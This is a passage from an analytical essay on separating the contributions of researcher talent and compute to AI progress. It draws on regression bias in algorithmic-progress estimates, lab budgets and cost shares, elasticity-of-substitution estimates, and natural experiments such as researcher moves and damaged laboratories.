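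After adjustment for developer and period, models from the major developers at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th percentile. On the mathematics test, the gap is 186-fold. Much of this residual variation must come from specialised models, lucky runs, errors in the compute figures and the like. For many fine-tuned models, Mertens and colleagues had to use the amount of data used to train the original base model. Still, the differences within companies are large enough to hide big differences between teams.

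If the company gives its better team the largest training runs, that team's skill raises β instead. Developer effects remove only differences that are the same for all of a company's models, so they cannot correct for this sorting.

Good ideas also spread between labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how techniques reach labs with less compute through gossip, published clues and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. When rivals copy an idea, the regression counts the resulting improvement in their models as shared progress. A lab whose researchers invented many of the field's methods could therefore have a small developer effect if other labs adopted them quickly.

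### Whitfill's objection

Shared progress is hard to measure. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured the loss, or error in predicting text, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their equation relates loss to the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the amount of training data and the date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

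This estimate is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year, which matches that interval. Tadepalli uses the 8.4-month figure as one of four estimates to calibrate a model of the intelligence explosion.

Whitfill objects that the equation makes the quality of algorithms depend only on the date. This would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university lab all had equally good algorithms in 2025. If they did not, and if quality was related to how much data or compute each lab used, the estimate is biased.

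The argument is easiest to follow with data as the only input. Let D be the amount of data, t the year and a the true annual rate of algorithmic progress. Let q be how much better a lab's algorithms are than the trend for that year. Then

ln(loss) = constant − β ln D − βa × t − βq

The analyst has no data on q and leaves it out. The estimated rate of progress is the coefficient on the year divided by the coefficient on data.

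If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, so the coefficient on data is too high. Because datasets grew over the years, the regression also attributes some of the improvement over time to data, so the coefficient on the year is too low. Both errors make progress look slower than it was. If labs with better algorithms use less data, both errors reverse.

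Whitfill proves that the bias always has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and q, provided that datasets grew, more data helps, algorithms improved and the covariance is not too negative. With a large sample, the estimate tends to

a − (a + g) × k / (V + k)

where k is that covariance, g is the annual growth rate of datasets and V is the variance of ln D around its own trend. The covariance is "too negative" if V + k falls below zero.

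Whitfill then simulated the bias using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample and assuming a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms differ between labs in the same year. Whitfill had to assume this amount, and he warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

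### Better algorithms with more compute, or with less

There are reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation between scale and algorithm quality. Companies with the largest datasets tend to have strong data engineering, which usually goes with skill in algorithms. Labs also give larger runs to methods that did well in small tests. If good researchers move to labs with more compute and bring better algorithms, that would also make the correlation positive.

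Some methods also work better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Labs with more compute therefore gained more from the same invention. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold. At small scale, the total gain was below 100-fold.

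On the other hand, Whitfill points out that a lab whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more data. Distillation also produces small models that look very efficient. A model trained with little compute is more likely to appear in a dataset if its methods were unusually good.

The last two reasons depend on which models an analyst includes, so the bias could change sign from one dataset to another. The correlation might be positive in a sample of leading companies' largest models and negative on a public leaderboard full of small distilled models.

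### Is the estimate nine times too high?

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence on the sign. Other researchers ran experiments that kept the algorithm fixed and found a β for data of about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04. If the true β is nine times as large and nothing else changes, progress was a ninth as fast, and the compute needed for a given loss halved every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill describes this as a first pass and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

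One such reason, which would leave the rate of progress unchanged, is that most versions of Ho and colleagues' equation omit the floor on loss. This floor is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly, but their data were too noisy to estimate it. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can reduce is only a tenth of the total. A 10 per cent cut in that part lowers the total by 1 per cent, so a true β of 0.37 would be estimated at about 0.04. The coefficient on the year shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two stays the same. This fits Ho and colleagues' statement that including the floor made no practical difference to their halving time.

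Whitfill's formulas also imply that selection cannot explain the whole gap. To shrink β from 0.37 to 0.04, k would have to be −0.89V, and the true rate of progress would then be

0.11 × estimated rate − 0.89g

The estimated rate is about 0.9 a year, so the true rate would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year. Datasets grew much faster than that, yet algorithms did not get worse. Whitfill's general objection still holds, but the factor of nine is weak evidence for the size of the bias.

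### The reply and newer estimates

In Epoch AI's article, one of the 2024 paper's authors calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He agrees that some labs clearly have better algorithms and data than others. He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, because estimates from different methods agree. His best guess has risen to about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 paper, this guess includes improvements made after the main training run.

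Agreement between estimates is reassuring only if they measure the same thing and have different biases. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Two measure the falling cost of training models, and the third measures the falling cost of running them, a decline the post attributes mostly to distillation. Most of the training estimates come from comparing existing models, so they could share the bias that Whitfill describes.

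The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues deals with part of the problem by estimating the return to compute only from models of different sizes that a single developer trained with the same algorithms and data. Within such a family, better algorithms can't explain why the larger models do better. The study uses three families of four Llama models each, all from Meta, and applies their average return to frontier models from all developers. It counts any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, which it estimates at about sixfold a year.

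When the same researchers ignored the families and fitted one line through all the models, the estimated return to compute rose from 0.168 to 0.22, and estimated progress fell to 2.7- to 3.5-fold a year. They expected this because algorithms improved while compute grew, and fitting a single line attributes the gains from both to compute. The comparison does not show whether better labs used more compute than other labs in the same year, because the fit does not adjust for release date.

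The accuracy of the family method depends on its estimate of the return to compute, which differs across the three families. The Llama 2 estimate implies that efficiency rises fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 estimate implies twentyfold. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year. The researchers could not explain why the return was so much lower for Llama 3.1. They also had to assume that compute helps every developer as much as it helps Meta. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the return for larger models was less than half that for smaller ones.

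These disagreements matter for the software feedback loop, because estimates of r, the return to research, rise in proportion to the logarithm of annual efficiency growth. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r roughly doubles. Epoch AI's article points out that estimates of r could also be too high. If most of the measured gains came from running a few inventions such as the Transformer at ever larger scale, growth in training compute produced much of the progress that is attributed to research effort in existing models.

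## What labs spend, what they pay and what researchers say

A lab's budget offers a way to estimate the weights of talent and compute without rating researchers or comparing models. Every year the lab decides whether to spend its next million dollars on people or chips. If it decides well, its spending shows how much it gets from each.

### From budgets to elasticities

Suppose the research production function is Cobb-Douglas, which is economists' name for the simple equation with σ at 1. Let w be the yearly cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. One per cent more researchers then costs 0.01wH and raises output by γ per cent, while one per cent more compute costs 0.01pC and raises output by β per cent. If a dollar spent on chips bought more progress than a dollar spent on people, the lab could gain by moving money from one to the other. A lab that has nothing left to gain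 this way must have

γ / wH = β / pC

It follows that compute's share of spending, its cost share, equals β/(β + γ), which is compute's weight.

This method uses wages instead of track records to measure researchers' talent. If labs pay researchers in proportion to what they contribute, someone twice as productive counts as two people in the wage bill, whatever her h-index. The method also needs no measure of output, but it gives only the ratio of the two elasticities. It can't distinguish elasticities of 0.30 and 0.15 from 0.60 and 0.30, because both pairs lead to the same budget split.

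A budget shows only what managers believe about the elasticities. Managers know far more than outsiders and can test their beliefs on a small scale. But they formed many of those beliefs by watching labs with both plenty of compute and excellent researchers succeed, so their judgement may be confounded too.

### OpenAI's budget for 2024

Analysts usually calculate compute's share from OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $700 million on salaries and $1,000 million on research compute. The share is 1,000/1,700, or 59 per cent.

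Both figures come from projections that OpenAI showed investors while raising money that autumn. The original report was probably *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024), published by the technology news site The Information. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* took the salary figure from The Information's account of the investor presentation. Epoch AI traced the compute figure to investor documents from September 2024 and warns that these are not completely reliable because they include projections for the last quarter.

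The $1 billion is also an accounting charge, which spreads the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put actual spending in 2024 at $2 billion. OpenAI reported another $3 billion for training compute. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together. Since final training runs account for only about a tenth of the $5 billion total, experiments and unreleased models probably took most of the rest.

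The salary figure is no more reliable, because it covers all employees, including those who do no research, but leaves out pay in stock. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's forecast loss for the year also left out stock pay. According to The Decoder, an earlier estimate by The Information put OpenAI's personnel costs for 2024 at up to $1.5 billion. Compute's share of spending depends heavily on which figures an analyst uses.

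| Compute counted | Staff costs counted | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion, research compute as reported | $0.7 billion | 59% |
| $2.0 billion, research compute if spread over two years | $0.7 billion | 74% |
| $4.5 billion, everything except final training runs | $0.7 billion | 87% |
| $1.0 billion, research compute as reported | $1.5 billion | 40% |
| $4.5 billion, everything except final training runs | $1.5 billion | 75% |

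In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use the same budget to get a weight of about two thirds. They averaged the simple 59 per cent with about 75 per cent, which they got by counting only research staff, adding equity and defining research and development more broadly. Most of these shares are well above the 29 to 44 per cent from the computer-vision regressions. Labour's weight in the table ranges from 13 to 60 per cent, and only the 60 per cent would exceed the 53 per cent that a software feedback loop needs on Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate of the return to research.

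Audited accounts have since become available, but they don't settle the question. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's research and development costs were $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 total to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. If all of that was for compute, compute made up at least 55 per cent of that year's research and development costs. The remainder could include salaries, shares, data and chips rented from other companies, but the published figures don't break it down.

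### When budgets mislead

The calculation assumes that a lab can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage, but often it can't. Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers at $1 million each and has to offer $1.01 million to attract one more. If it has to give everyone else the same raise, the new researcher costs about $2 million a year. The lab will therefore stop hiring while an extra researcher is still worth far more than her salary. If researchers at OpenAI were worth twice their pay at the margin, the $700 million spent on labour would count as $1.4 billion, and compute's weight would fall from 59 to 42 per cent. A shortage of chips causes the opposite error, because the lab spends less on compute than it would like at current prices.

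Labs also buy compute to serve customers. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which compute improves research, research improves products, and revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, and its revenue grew about tenfold. Chips that a lab buys for its customers can run experiments when demand is low, and researchers can learn from training runs for commercial products. The amount counted as research therefore depends partly on accounting choices. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Both totals combine the cost of experiments with the cost of running Claude for paying users.

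Another problem is that the equation describes a lab that can adjust both inputs to its current needs, but labs order compute years ahead. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that falls due by 2030. A growing lab may well have more or fewer chips this year than its current staff can use productively.

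Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. The chips that run those models are counted as compute, but they do work that people used to do. If a lab spent $200 million of its $1 billion research compute budget on running coding agents, counting that money as labour would reduce compute to $800 million and raise labour from $700 million to $900 million. Compute's share would fall from 59 to 47 per cent. This problem mostly affects budgets from after 2024.

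### What very high pay shows

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers this large could mean that a few people make an enormous difference to AI progress, but they could also result from small differences in ability, in at least two ways.

A researcher's value to a lab depends partly on the scale of the resources she directs. If her judgement had made OpenAI's $10.59 billion of research spending at Microsoft 1 per cent more productive, she would have been worth about $106 million to the company that year. At a lab with a budget of $10 million, the same improvement would have been worth $100,000. Sherwin Rosen explained this effect in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981): when one person's work can reach a very large market, a small advantage in talent can bring a huge advantage in income. The researcher's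 pay would then be a fair measure of her value to the company, but that value would reflect talent multiplied by compute. An analyst who used pay to rank researchers' talent would face the same confounding as with citations.

The other is rivalry. If two labs are competing for a market worth $100 billion to whichever gets there first, a researcher who raises one lab's chance of winning from 50 to 50.1 per cent is worth $100 million to it. Her current employer would lose the same amount if she left, so it would be willing to match the offer. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed contests like this, in which rewards depend on who finishes ahead, not by how much. Both labs would be right to pay her $100 million, even though she might bring the product to market only a few days earlier.

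Those who think talent has large returns can reply that labs would not keep making such offers if the people they hired turned out to be only slightly better than the alternatives. That is a fair point about how much the researchers are worth to the labs, but it doesn't establish how much they speed up AI progress. If pay reflects rivalry between labs, it should fall when one lab gets far ahead, whereas if it reflects large differences in ability, the best researchers should achieve far more than their colleagues with the same compute.

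Rivalry between labs complicates the cost-share method because it can raise labour's share of spending without researchers becoming more productive. Stock pay adds to the difficulty because its value depends on what investors think the whole company is worth, including its products and its contracts for chips. *OpenAI's First Half Results* lists stock payments to employees among the company's largest expenses in the first half of 2025.

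### Four labs and two answers

Cost shares equal elasticities only if production is Cobb-Douglas. If labs can replace people with compute more easily than Cobb-Douglas implies, compute's share rises as chips get cheaper, so one year's budget is a poor guide to the next year's. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how labs respond to prices.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (Those years add up to 25 observations, but the main regressions use 27.) The baseline equation is

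log(C/H) = company effect + σ log(w/p)

where C is research compute and H is the number of employees. The company effect removes any difference between labs that stays the same over the years. The equation compares inputs with prices, so it needs no measure of research output.

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and people strong substitutes. The other version, which counts experiments near the scale of a lab's largest models, adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression, and the estimate drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

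The same facts can give both answers. Suppose the price of chips halves while wages stay the same. A lab keeps its staff constant, buys six times as much research compute and makes its largest training runs six times as big. In the baseline version, halving the price has raised compute per researcher sixfold, so σ is 2.58, since 2^2.58 is about 6. In the other version, each frontier-scale experiment uses six times as much compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much. The lab still runs the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher cost, so σ is zero.

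Which version is right depends on whether small experiments are enough to develop large models, and spending data can't be used to determine that. Whitfill and Wu argue against the baseline because adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which they say should not have happened if the baseline were correct. But they had no separate data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Training compute is therefore part of the quantity the regression is meant to explain, and adding it would change the estimate even if the baseline were correct, unless the baseline fitted the data perfectly. The same assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every lab in every year, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

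The assumed amounts are also far too low. Renting a third of the compute in Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, would have cost roughly $25 million, compared with the $1 billion in the investor documents. This error would not affect σ if it were the same proportion every year, but it would if it grew as chips got cheaper.

The baseline estimate is less stable than Whitfill and Wu imply when they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. With a different way of calculating the price of compute, it is 0.89, which would make compute a bottleneck. The frontier version gives values near or below zero in every check.

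The baseline estimate may also be high because several things changed at once. From 2014 to 2024, chips got cheaper, labs grew richer and researchers learned that larger models work better. The regression has no year effects, so it attributes the whole rise in compute per employee to prices, including any part that came from investors' enthusiasm or new ideas about scaling.

### When researchers get better

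Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally able. Suppose instead that average quality, q, rose as the labs acquired more compute. If a researcher of quality 2 does the work of two people of quality 1, the lab has qH units of labour and pays w/q for each. Putting these into the baseline equation gives

log(C/H) = company effect + σ log(w/p) + (1 − σ) log q

If researcher quality rises by b per cent for every 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, a regression that ignores quality gives an estimate of σ + (1 − σ)b instead of σ. When b is between 0 and 1, the estimate lies between the true σ and 1. For example, if b is 0.25, an estimate of 2.58 would imply a true σ of about 3.1.

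Good researchers may be more like extra compute than extra people, because they choose better experiments. In that case q multiplies C instead of H, the last term becomes (σ − 1) log q, and the estimate is biased away from 1. An estimate of 2.58 would then imply a true value of about 2.3. Neither kind of quality moves the estimate across 1, so rising quality alone can't explain why the two versions disagree.

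The local-wage instrument addresses the worry that rising productivity increases both researchers' pay and their compute, since wages for skilled workers in general should be much less affected. It could also reduce the effect of random errors in the labs' wage figures, many of which Whitfill and Wu had to estimate from job advertisements and salary websites.

With the instrument, the estimates are 2.77 for the baseline and 0.13 for the frontier version, close to the original ones. However, much of the instrument's apparent strength may come from local wages rising over time along with the other variables. A standard test of how well the instrument predicts relative prices gives 125 in the baseline, far above the usual minimum of 10, but only 9.9 when the regression includes training compute, which also grew over the period.

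Control-function methods, such as the one by Olley and Pakes, use a lab's investment to estimate its hidden productivity. The analyst first relates output to staff and to a flexible function of existing compute and new chip orders. This function captures the combined effect of compute and hidden productivity. To separate the two, the analyst assumes that each year's productivity depends on the previous year's, plus an unpredictable change. The analyst then chooses the value of β that leaves those changes unrelated to compute the lab had already ordered.

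This method would require yearly figures on output, staff, compute and orders from many more than four labs, including labs that closed. A large company could perhaps use records of its own research teams instead. Even then, hidden productivity would include private methods and code as well as any lasting talent that a headcount misses, so the method might improve the estimate for compute without giving a separate one for talent.

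### Five decades of papers, patents and benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk apply the cost-share method to an entire industry and use the result to explain AI progress since the 1970s. In 2017, US organisations that provided scientific research and development services spent about 80 per cent of their value added on pay, so they take 0.8 as labour's elasticity. They also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. The two elasticities must therefore add up to 1, which makes compute's elasticity 0.2.

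This subtraction counts everything other than pay as compute, including buildings, laboratory equipment and profit. Douglas and Verstyuk accept that 0.2 could be an upper bound for this reason. Without the assumption of constant returns, the spending figures would show only that labour's elasticity is four times compute's. Values of 0.6 and 0.15, or 1.0 and 0.25, would fit them equally well.

The industry also includes many kinds of research that need little compute. The same method gives compute a weight of 0.2 in this industry and 0.59 or more at OpenAI, at least with the lower salary figure. Both budgets could be right, but they are hard to reconcile with a single elasticity for all AI research over five decades.

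Douglas and Verstyuk then compare the model's predictions with the growth of papers, patents and benchmark scores. To avoid transmission bias, they do not estimate the elasticities from these series and adjust only the height of each curve. The model explains 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents.

Such figures are less impressive when every series rises steadily. In natural logarithms, computing resources grew by about 35 per cent a year and papers by 7 per cent, which an elasticity of 0.2 for compute explains on its own. But if, for example, the number of researchers grew by 4 per cent a year, elasticities of 0.1 for compute and 0.9 for labour would also give about 7 per cent. Papers could also have grown at that rate without any effect from compute, if researchers became steadily more productive for other reasons. Only departures from the trend could show which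 explanation is right. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves point out that several decades of annual data, with each year much like the one before, make a small sample.

The answer also depends on how output is measured. For compute to explain the faster growth of benchmark results without a contribution from more researchers, its elasticity would have to be between 0.67 and 0.8. Douglas and Verstyuk cite Nvidia's revenue as evidence that AI took a growing share of all computing. It rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022, but a sixfold rise over 12 years would shorten the predicted doubling time only from ten years to seven. They also consider the compute used to train milestone models, which doubled every six months over the same period. At an elasticity of 0.2, this would give a doubling time of two and a half years, which fits the benchmarks,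 but the number of papers should then have grown just as fast, and it did not.

### Asking researchers

Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023), in *The Main Resource is the Human*, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. More of them saw talent than compute as the main constraint on their work. The survey predates most of the growth in lab spending described above, so it is better evidence about AI research in general at that time than about today's leading labs.

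Even a current survey would be hard to turn into elasticities, because researchers compare an extra colleague with extra compute given what they already have. Suppose compute's true weight is a third everywhere. A university team that spends $300,000 on people and $30,000 on compute would gain five times as much from spending its next dollar on compute as from spending it on people. OpenAI, with the salaries and research compute it reported for 2024, would gain nearly three times as much from spending it on people. The professor and the OpenAI manager would correctly name different bottlenecks, compute and talent respectively, even though research works the same way in both places.

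Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. An academic with four GPUs may choose questions that four GPUs can answer, then truthfully report that compute doesn't hold her back. Colleagues who wanted to train large models may already have left for companies, where a survey of academics would miss them. Both effects make compute look less important among people with little of it, while the next-dollar comparison makes it look more important, so it is unclear whether an average answer overstates or understates its importance.

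Asking researchers about specific changes would be more useful. If a researcher expects to work at 80 per cent of her current speed with half the compute, and at 70 per cent with half the colleagues, her answers imply elasticities of 0.32 and 0.51, and a weight for compute of 38 per cent. Such answers would allow direct comparisons between researchers at rich and poor labs. They would still be guesses, since few researchers have done the same work with half the compute.

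## Natural experiments: researchers who move, equipment that is lost or gained

Some researchers have worked with very different amounts of compute because they changed jobs. If a researcher's output triples after she joins a large lab, talent is unlikely to explain the increase, since she is the same person. A fire, a new machine or a sudden death can also change one input to research while leaving the others roughly the same. Economists call such events natural experiments because they separate causes that usually occur together, though nobody planned them for that purpose.

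### Two researchers who swap labs

The standard model for people who change employers comes from Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*. They used it to explain the pay of more than one million French workers at over 500,000 firms. Applied to research, and leaving out observable characteristics such as education, the model is

log output = person effect + employer effect + error

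The person effect stays with a researcher wherever she works. The employer effect is the same for everyone at a lab.

Suppose Carla works at a rich lab and Dev at a poor one, and they then swap labs. The numbers are invented units of output per year.

| Researcher | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 12, at the rich lab | 4, at the poor lab |
| Dev | 2, at the poor lab | 6, at the rich lab |

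Carla and Dev each produce three times as much at the rich lab as at the poor one, and Carla produces twice as much as Dev at either lab. The original sixfold gap between them was therefore a factor of two from the researcher multiplied by a factor of three from the lab.

Comparing both moves in the swap also cancels out the effect of general progress. If better software had raised everyone's output by 50 per cent in the meantime, Carla's output would have fallen from 12 only to 6, and Dev's would have risen from 2 to 9. We would estimate from her move alone that the rich lab doubles output, and from his alone that it multiplies output by 4.5. The geometric mean of these estimates is 3, the correct figure.

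Real data rarely contain exact swaps, but the method can combine many moves. If some people moved between labs A and B and others between B and C, an analyst can compare A with C even if nobody moved directly between them.

This design doesn't need a track record to measure talent. It also allows any amount of sorting, since person and employer effects can be correlated in any way. In France, Abowd and colleagues found that differences between people explained more of the variation in pay than differences between firms.

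A study of movers could also measure contamination, the effect of compute on a researcher's record (κ). In the earlier example of two statistical repairs, κ was unknown and compute's elasticity was 0.03 + 0.30κ. Suppose that movers' citations for new work rose by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent more compute at their new lab. Better colleagues and data would presumably account for some of that rise, so κ would be at most 0.5 and compute's elasticity at most 0.18, down from an upper limit of 0.30 without the study.

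### What the swap assumes

The model assumes that people's prospects were not already changing when they moved. Labs can hire the most able people without biasing the result, because the person effect accounts for ability. But if the rich lab hired Dev because his output was about to double wherever he worked, his output would rise from 2 to 12 units, and the lab's estimated advantage would be 4.2-fold instead of threefold. If the lab instead hired him after a lucky year in which he produced 4 units rather than his usual 2, his gain would look smaller and the estimate would fall to 2.1-fold.

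The model also assumes that no lab suits one researcher better than another. Suppose moving from the poor lab to the rich one quadruples Carla's output but only doubles Dev's. If she is one and a half times as productive as he is at the poor lab, she is three times as productive at the rich one, so no single number describes the difference in talent between them.

This assumption depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1, the logarithms of talent and compute add up, as the model requires. When σ is below 1, a more talented researcher gains proportionally more from extra compute, because a shortage of compute limits her work more. Comparing how much strong and weak researchers gain from joining the same lab could therefore give evidence on σ, which data on lab spending have not settled. The evidence would be weak if people choose labs that suit them for other reasons.

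### When few people move

An employer effect estimated from one or two movers depends heavily on chance. If the estimate for a lab is too high, the estimated person effects of everyone who stayed there are too low by the same amount, because the two must add up to their actual output. These errors make employers look more important than they are, and good researchers look less concentrated at good labs than they are.

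For example, suppose that person and employer effects each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the employer estimates contain errors with a variance of 0.5, those errors enter the person estimates with the opposite sign. The estimated correlation then falls to 0, and the estimated variance of the employer effects rises to 1.5.

*High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) compared two methods on Austrian records. The model of Abowd and colleagues showed no correlation between workers and firms, but a method designed for data with few observations per worker and firm gave a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6. Kline's (2024) review, *Firm Wage Effects*, reports that the firms that pay most also tend to be more productive and to employ people with better credentials. An analyst who applied the Abowd model to AI labs could easily miss a great deal of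 sorting.

### Moves to AI labs

AI labs recruit people who have just succeeded or seem about to, so the assumption that moves are unrelated to researchers' prospects is doubtful. An analyst can check this by examining each mover's output in the years before the move. However, many papers published just after a move describe work done at the old lab, so it is hard to tell when a mover's output changed.

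Researchers also move mostly from universities to companies. Because few move the other way, an analyst has to use researchers who stayed to estimate how much a mover's output would have grown anyway, and those who stayed may have had worse prospects.

Outsiders often cannot observe the output of researchers who move. Companies keep much of their most valuable work secret, and papers about large models can have hundreds of authors. A researcher might stop publishing in the year she starts to have the most influence on AI progress.

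The labs also change quickly. OpenAI had far more compute in 2025 than in 2023, so researchers who joined in those two years did not get the same employer effect. An analyst could estimate a separate effect for each year, but would then have even fewer movers for each estimate. Researchers also tend to move in groups and take know-how with them. If five colleagues leave together, each one's person effect includes some of the value of the other four.

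Even a perfect estimate of the employer effect would not isolate the effect of compute, because a lab also provides colleagues, engineers and data. Relating employer effects to compute alone would attribute the effects of these other resources to compute, which is the same omitted-variable bias as before.

Researchers' moves between teams at one company would help separate the effects of talent and compute if the teams had different compute budgets but shared code and data. Companies have the records to study this, though managers probably move people to the projects they consider most promising.

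### The dismissal of scientists and the bombing of their universities

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. About a decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the dismissals to estimate how losing human capital affected scientific output, and the bombing to estimate the effect of losing physical capital.

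A 10 per cent loss of human capital reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the same percentage loss of physical capital. Output later recovered from the loss of physical capital, but the reduction from the loss of human capital lasted.

The short-run effects suggest that losing a given percentage of human capital did four times as much harm as losing the same percentage of physical capital. If that ratio reflected elasticities, physical capital would have a weight of 0.05/0.25, or 20 per cent. That weight could be too low for two reasons. The dismissed scientists may have been better than average, so that losing 10 per cent of staff meant losing more than 10 per cent of talent. Bombs may also have destroyed buildings while the most important instruments survived elsewhere. But air raids disrupted scientists' lives as well as their equipment, which would make the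 weight too high.

The difference in how long the effects lasted is easy to misread. Suppose that a university loses equipment and then replaces it. If Δc(t) is the remaining shortfall in log equipment after t years, the loss of log output is

β × Δc(t)

The effect of losing equipment falls to zero once all of it is replaced, however large the elasticity β is. A recovery therefore shows that the university could replace its equipment, not that equipment was unimportant. Lost scientists were harder to replace. To estimate an elasticity from a shock, an analyst has to know how much of the input was missing each year.

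### Equipment that nobody sells

In a more recent study, *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) found lasting damage from lost equipment. They identified 102 fires, natural disasters, acts of vandalism and other events that damaged research laboratories between 1980 and 2012. They left out accidents that seemed to result from scientists' carelessness and events that killed or injured scientists, so that the loss of equipment would be the main change. They compared the heads of 244 damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists at other institutions.

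After the damage, the affected scientists published 16 per cent fewer papers than the comparison group, or 18 per cent fewer when weighted by impact. Their output showed no sign of recovery after 20 years. The reduction was large after losses of at least $100,000 and close to zero after smaller ones. Departmental colleagues whose laboratories escaped damage did not publish less, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

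The effect depended on what the scientists lost. Losing equipment they could buy again reduced their output for two years at most, but losing specialised capital, which they had made themselves, caused a lasting reduction. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 caused about $4 million in damage, but one affected scientist considered the worst loss to be genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

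Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain this with a model in which a scientist spends a share i of her time building specialised capital, K, with generic equipment, G. In each period,

growth of K = i × G

research output = (1 − i) × A × K^b

where A is the productivity of her topic and b is the return to specialised capital. After a fire she has to spend time rebuilding K, and her generic equipment is older than it was when she started. In the model she never catches up with where she would have been, unless she changes to a better topic. The data partly support this. Scientists in older laboratories changed topics more often and recovered, and those in very old laboratories who lost only standard equipment became more productive, presumably because the replacements were better. But Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that the heads of older laboratories may also have had more seniority and better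 access to resources.

They see no contradiction with Waldinger's results, because a department can recover by renovating or hiring new people even if the scientists who lost their equipment never recover.

The distinction matters for AI because chips are standard products, while datasets, code and trained models are specialised capital that researchers build with time and compute. A data-centre fire would not normally destroy this specialised capital, since labs keep copies, but a researcher who changes companies usually has to leave it behind. Her new employer may have more chips, but she has to rebuild her tools, so her output in the first years after the move could understate both her talent and the value of the new lab.

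### A new machine attracts people

The Diamond Light Source is a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying very small objects. The British government first planned to build it at Daresbury, near Manchester, but chose a site near Oxford in 2000 after a public dispute. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, used the rejected site as a comparison because both sites had been serious candidates. This comparison addresses the objection that governments put expensive machines where science is already growing.

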